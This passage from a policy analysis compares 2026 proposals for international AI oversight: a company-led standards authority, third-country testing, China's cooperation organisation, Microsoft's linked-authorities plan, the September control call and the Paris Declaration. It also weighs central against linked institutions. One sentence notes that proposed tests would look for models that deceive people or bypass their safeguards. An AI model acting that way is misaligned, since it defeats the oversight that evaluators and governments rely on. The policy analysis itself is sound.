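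Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a U.S.-led global AI watchdog and wanted it working before the end of the year (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). In mid-September, OpenAI confirmed that the largest AI companies were working on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had already advised President Trump against the idea, Gold (2026) reported in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*.

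The three companies then decided to go ahead without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relayed a report that they hoped to launch the authority by early 2027, after a draft White House order for a federally supervised body had stalled. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. Li, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, reported that the founders had not decided whether the authority would run tests itself or how it would divide the work with the US government's testing centre. They did not expect its first round of evaluations to cover Meta or many open-source developers.

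Without government backing, the new authority would lack the main source of FINRA's power. American law requires brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, so a broker it expels loses its business. An AI company that failed the new authority's tests could leave. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, says that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour by themselves. Someone also has to require the company to fix what the testers find. Insurers and large buyers could apply some of that pressure by requiring companies to pass the tests, but neither group has promised to.

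### Third countries, China and Microsoft

American and Chinese officials are unlikely to let each other inspect their best models, so a third country might inspect them instead. Kim Myung-joo, who directs South Korea's AI safety institute, said in September 2026 that Korea would be willing to do this if the need arose. He called this a hope for the future and said that Korea would first need stronger frontier technology and testing skills, according to Kim Dong-won (2026), in *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다*. In August, he had told British officials that Korea would readily take part if the national institutes ran the evaluations jointly.

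China might not accept a verdict from Korea alone, because Korea is an American ally, so a joint evaluation would be more convincing. It could also reduce mistakes. If three countries each had a 10 per cent chance of reaching the wrong verdict, and their mistakes were independent, a majority of them would be wrong less than 3 per cent of the time. The countries would first have to agree on the test set-up, since Korea and Singapore got very different scores from the same model. They would also need permission to test closed American models.

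China proposed its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2025. Premier Li Qiang announced the plan in Shanghai, which China suggested as the headquarters. The stated aims were to share the benefits of AI more widely, especially with developing countries, and to coordinate rules and technical standards. The announcement did not specify who would test systems, what standard they would have to meet, or what the penalty would be for failing. The organization might appeal to governments that have no seat in the American plans, but China and the United States could also end up with rival sets of rules. The gap between them was widening by July 2026, judging by the title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

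Microsoft proposes linking national authorities. In *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026), it called on governments to require testing of the most advanced models before release and to set standards for safety and robustness. Countries would align their test methods, rules of evidence and evaluator qualifications. One country could then accept another's assessment if their requirements were equivalent.

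Countries would each name a contact point for incidents, use compatible categories to classify them, and practise their response in cross-border exercises. Governments would require reports of the most serious incidents and protect those who shared near misses. They would pass laws in advance that let them respond in steps, from demanding more information to restricting a developer's access to computing power. Microsoft builds AI and sells it around the world, so it would save money if one assessment counted in many countries. But it would leave the final decisions to governments, unlike the three companies behind the Standards Authority.

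The table compares the plans. "Not settled" means that the available accounts give no answer.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who sets the pass mark | Who receives reports | What happens to those who refuse | Who is outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research hub, 2019 | Not settled | Nobody, though the hub helps to develop norms | Not settled | Nothing | Not settled |
| IAIO, 2023 | National regulators, or the IAIO on request | The IAIO sets minimum standards | National regulators, with the IAIO sharing information on risks | Loss of export markets and perhaps of chips | Uncertified countries and all military AI |
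| Hassabis's body, July 2026 | The body, with US agencies | The body | Not settled | Nothing at first, later no release in the US | Models below the frontier |
| Standards Authority, September 2026 | Outside testers, perhaps also the authority | The authority | Not settled, but the authority writes the rules | Not settled | At first, Meta and many open-source developers |
| Third-country testing | Institutes such as South Korea's | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
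| China's organisation, 2025 | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| Microsoft's plan, December 2026 | Companies, independent evaluators and governments | Governments | National authorities and contact points | Legal restrictions | Less advanced models, for compulsory government tests |

Only three of the plans include a penalty. The IAIO would rely on trade, Hassabis's body on access to the American market, and Microsoft's plan on national law. In each case governments would supply the power, so a new institution's strength would depend on the laws its members passed for it.

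### What governments signed in 2026

Leaders issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026. The official list has 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave 21 countries, possibly because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The United States, China, India, Britain, France and Japan had not signed at that point, though the list remained open.

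The leaders made three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, with enough access for the evaluators to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should further develop and coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
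- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". It would be able to set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI capabilities crossed certain thresholds.

All three are requests. The leaders did not promise to require testing in their own countries, and they asked UN members only to explore a new institution.

The Paris Declaration of 9 November goes further, because its signatories make commitments of their own. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway had also backed the September call, and France, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom were new. Together, the two lists cover 24 countries, but not the United States, China, India or South Korea. The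 companies on the Paris list include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google or Meta.

The commitments in the declaration sit beside much weaker language.

| Subject | What signatories commit to | What they only recognise or will explore |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A common framework, with non-sensitive findings published in a standard format and a shared public repository | The part that the International Network can play in making results comparable |
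| Safety standards | Strict compliance with standards that national authorities set or recognise | Incentives to put safety first from the design stage |
| Independent testing | Developers' support for it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Nothing further |
| Shutdown | Developers' ability to shut down models under their control | Nothing further |
| Incidents | Information sharing, reporting and early warning systems | Shared categories, timely exchange of serious cases, and whether a cooperation mechanism would help |
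| Liability | Nothing | Clearer responsibility for large-scale damage, including across borders |
| Whistleblowers | Governments' provision of secure and confidential channels | Nothing further |

Even the commitments are political promises, with no deadline and no penalty. The firmest may be the promise to publish findings in a standard format, because outsiders can see whether it is kept. Publication would help buyers most if the institutes also named the models they tested. The promise on alerts is less definite than it appears, because the signatories have not yet agreed on what counts as an incident or whether they need a common mechanism. The reporting pilot that Singapore proposed in October could settle both questions, but Singapore did not sign in Paris.

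On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Neither of the two statements sets a deadline. But he cannot oblige states to meet his, and the countries with the most advanced AI have the least need for an institution run by others.

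### One central body or several linked ones

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, used the history of trade, climate and other agreements to assess whether AI needs a single organisation. They found advantages in both centralised and decentralised governance. For robustness, the choice depends largely on how quickly an institution could start, whom it would cover, who could capture it and how easily it could correct a mistake.

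Central bodies are slow to set up. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on cutting tariffs by 26 per cent. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a cut of 38 per cent. The rules for bringing a treaty into force can make the delay much longer. Suppose each of 20 governments independently had a 90 per cent chance of ratifying a treaty within two years. A treaty that needed all 20 ratifications would have a 12 per cent chance of getting them in that time, while one that needed any 15 would have a chance of about 99 per cent.

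Linked bodies can start sooner because most of them already exist, but they may spend years working out whether their rules are equivalent. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that nearly all the jurisdictions it studied address the same four functions in similar terms but differ in almost everything else. Of the 17 that define which general-purpose models their rules cover, 15 rely on a written description or on the type of content a model produces. Only the EU and South Korea use a property of the model itself, together with a numerical threshold. These differences would immediately obstruct Microsoft's plan for mutual acceptance, because two countries cannot recognise each other's test of a model that only one of them regulates.

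A central body makes it easier for countries with few experts to take part, because a small government can send a delegation to one organisation but cannot follow a dozen networks and committees. However, strict rules may keep the most powerful countries away. Cihon and colleagues point out that negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. A central AI body would face the same choice between strong rules and wide membership. Linked bodies let a reluctant power take part in some of the work. The United States, for example, takes part in the International Network but has signed neither of the 2026 statements.

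Both arrangements are open to capture, in which an industry gains control of the body that regulates it. A central body gives lobbyists a single target, but if the work is spread over many bodies, large companies can afford to send people to all of them, as they already do to standards committees. The cost of compliance can also favour large companies. A $20 million assessment takes 0.2 per cent of revenue from a company with sales of $10 billion, but 20 per cent from one with sales of $100 million. Hassabis would spare most small companies by exempting models below the frontier, though the new body would need enough independence to decide where the frontier lies. Industry funding makes that independence harder to achieve, unless companies pay a fixed levy that they cannot withhold after a bad result.

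Lock-in is the strongest reason to avoid a single worldwide pass mark. If a central body had adopted the single-step attack described earlier as its test, every member country would have missed the weaknesses that a multi-step attack exposes. With several bodies, at least one might have used the stronger attack and published the result. Cihon and colleagues suggest reducing this risk with sunset clauses, under which a rule expires unless members renew it. Such clauses would suit lists of attacks particularly well.

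Separate bodies can make mistakes that a central one would be more likely to notice. From 1987 the treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases that became a serious climate problem. Similarly, a security agency might require a car's vision model to resist attack, while the road regulator required high accuracy on ordinary pictures. Since making a model more robust usually reduces its accuracy somewhat, the carmaker might be unable to satisfy both. A company can also apply to the most lenient body, as the rules on driverless cars already allow.

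Dividing the work does best overall, though no single arrangement does best on all four tests. A small central office could keep the shared definitions, the current list of attacks and the incident form, and send urgent warnings to every member. National and sector regulators would test the software and set the pass mark for each use. An error in the central list would still spread widely, but regulators could add their own tests, and a yearly expiry date would force a review. Countries could start with this office and add the trade measures in the IAIO plan later, if enough large markets supported them.

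The International Network could host such an office, since it has already published a guide to testing. But China is not a member, and the United States has promised to promote its own interests there. Cihon and colleagues warn that a new organisation cannot settle a dispute between great powers and may only give them another place to pursue it. The United States and China might accept warnings through the incident channel they have announced, even if neither accepted the other's tests.

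### What plans for frontier models would leave undone

The institutional plans and statements of 2026 concern the most capable general-purpose models. Most of the software that reads road signs, finds tumours or recognises ships is much smaller. By a rough calculation, training the image classifier ResNet-50 takes about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, around 1/300,000 of the level at which Trager and colleagues suggest requiring a licence. Hassabis would exempt all models below the frontier, so the review he proposes would not cover a car's vision model, even if it failed in low sun and the failure killed someone.

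The tests would also look for different problems. Hassabis emphasises dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and attempts by a model to deceive people or bypass its safeguards. A model could pass tests for all of these and still write the wrong dose in a hospital letter. Microsoft mentions robustness, but a government test before release cannot cover every product that companies later base on a model, though the makers of those products could still build on the results.

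For cars, someone would still have to collect mileage and crash records in the same units and help approval authorities examine machine-learning software. The UN vehicle forum is the natural place for this because many of its members already recognise one another's approvals. Medical regulators would still have to agree on how to judge software updates, but they could do so in their own international forum without waiting for a world AI organisation.

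These sector forums would need to be connected to any new warning system. Suppose researchers found a sticker pattern that fooled an image encoder used in a chatbot, a delivery robot and a car. The Paris signatories give "serious cyber and AI control incidents" as examples of what to share, and a sticker on a road sign might not count as either. If the car regulator received no warning, it could approve a vehicle with a weakness that another authority already knew about.

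The proposed institutions would leave out weapons almost entirely. Trager and colleagues exclude military AI because they expect agreement on it to take longer, and the Paris signatories do not mention armed forces. An agreement on encounters between autonomous systems would need military officers who could identify a stray drone and contact its owner within minutes, and none of the proposed institutions would employ such officers.
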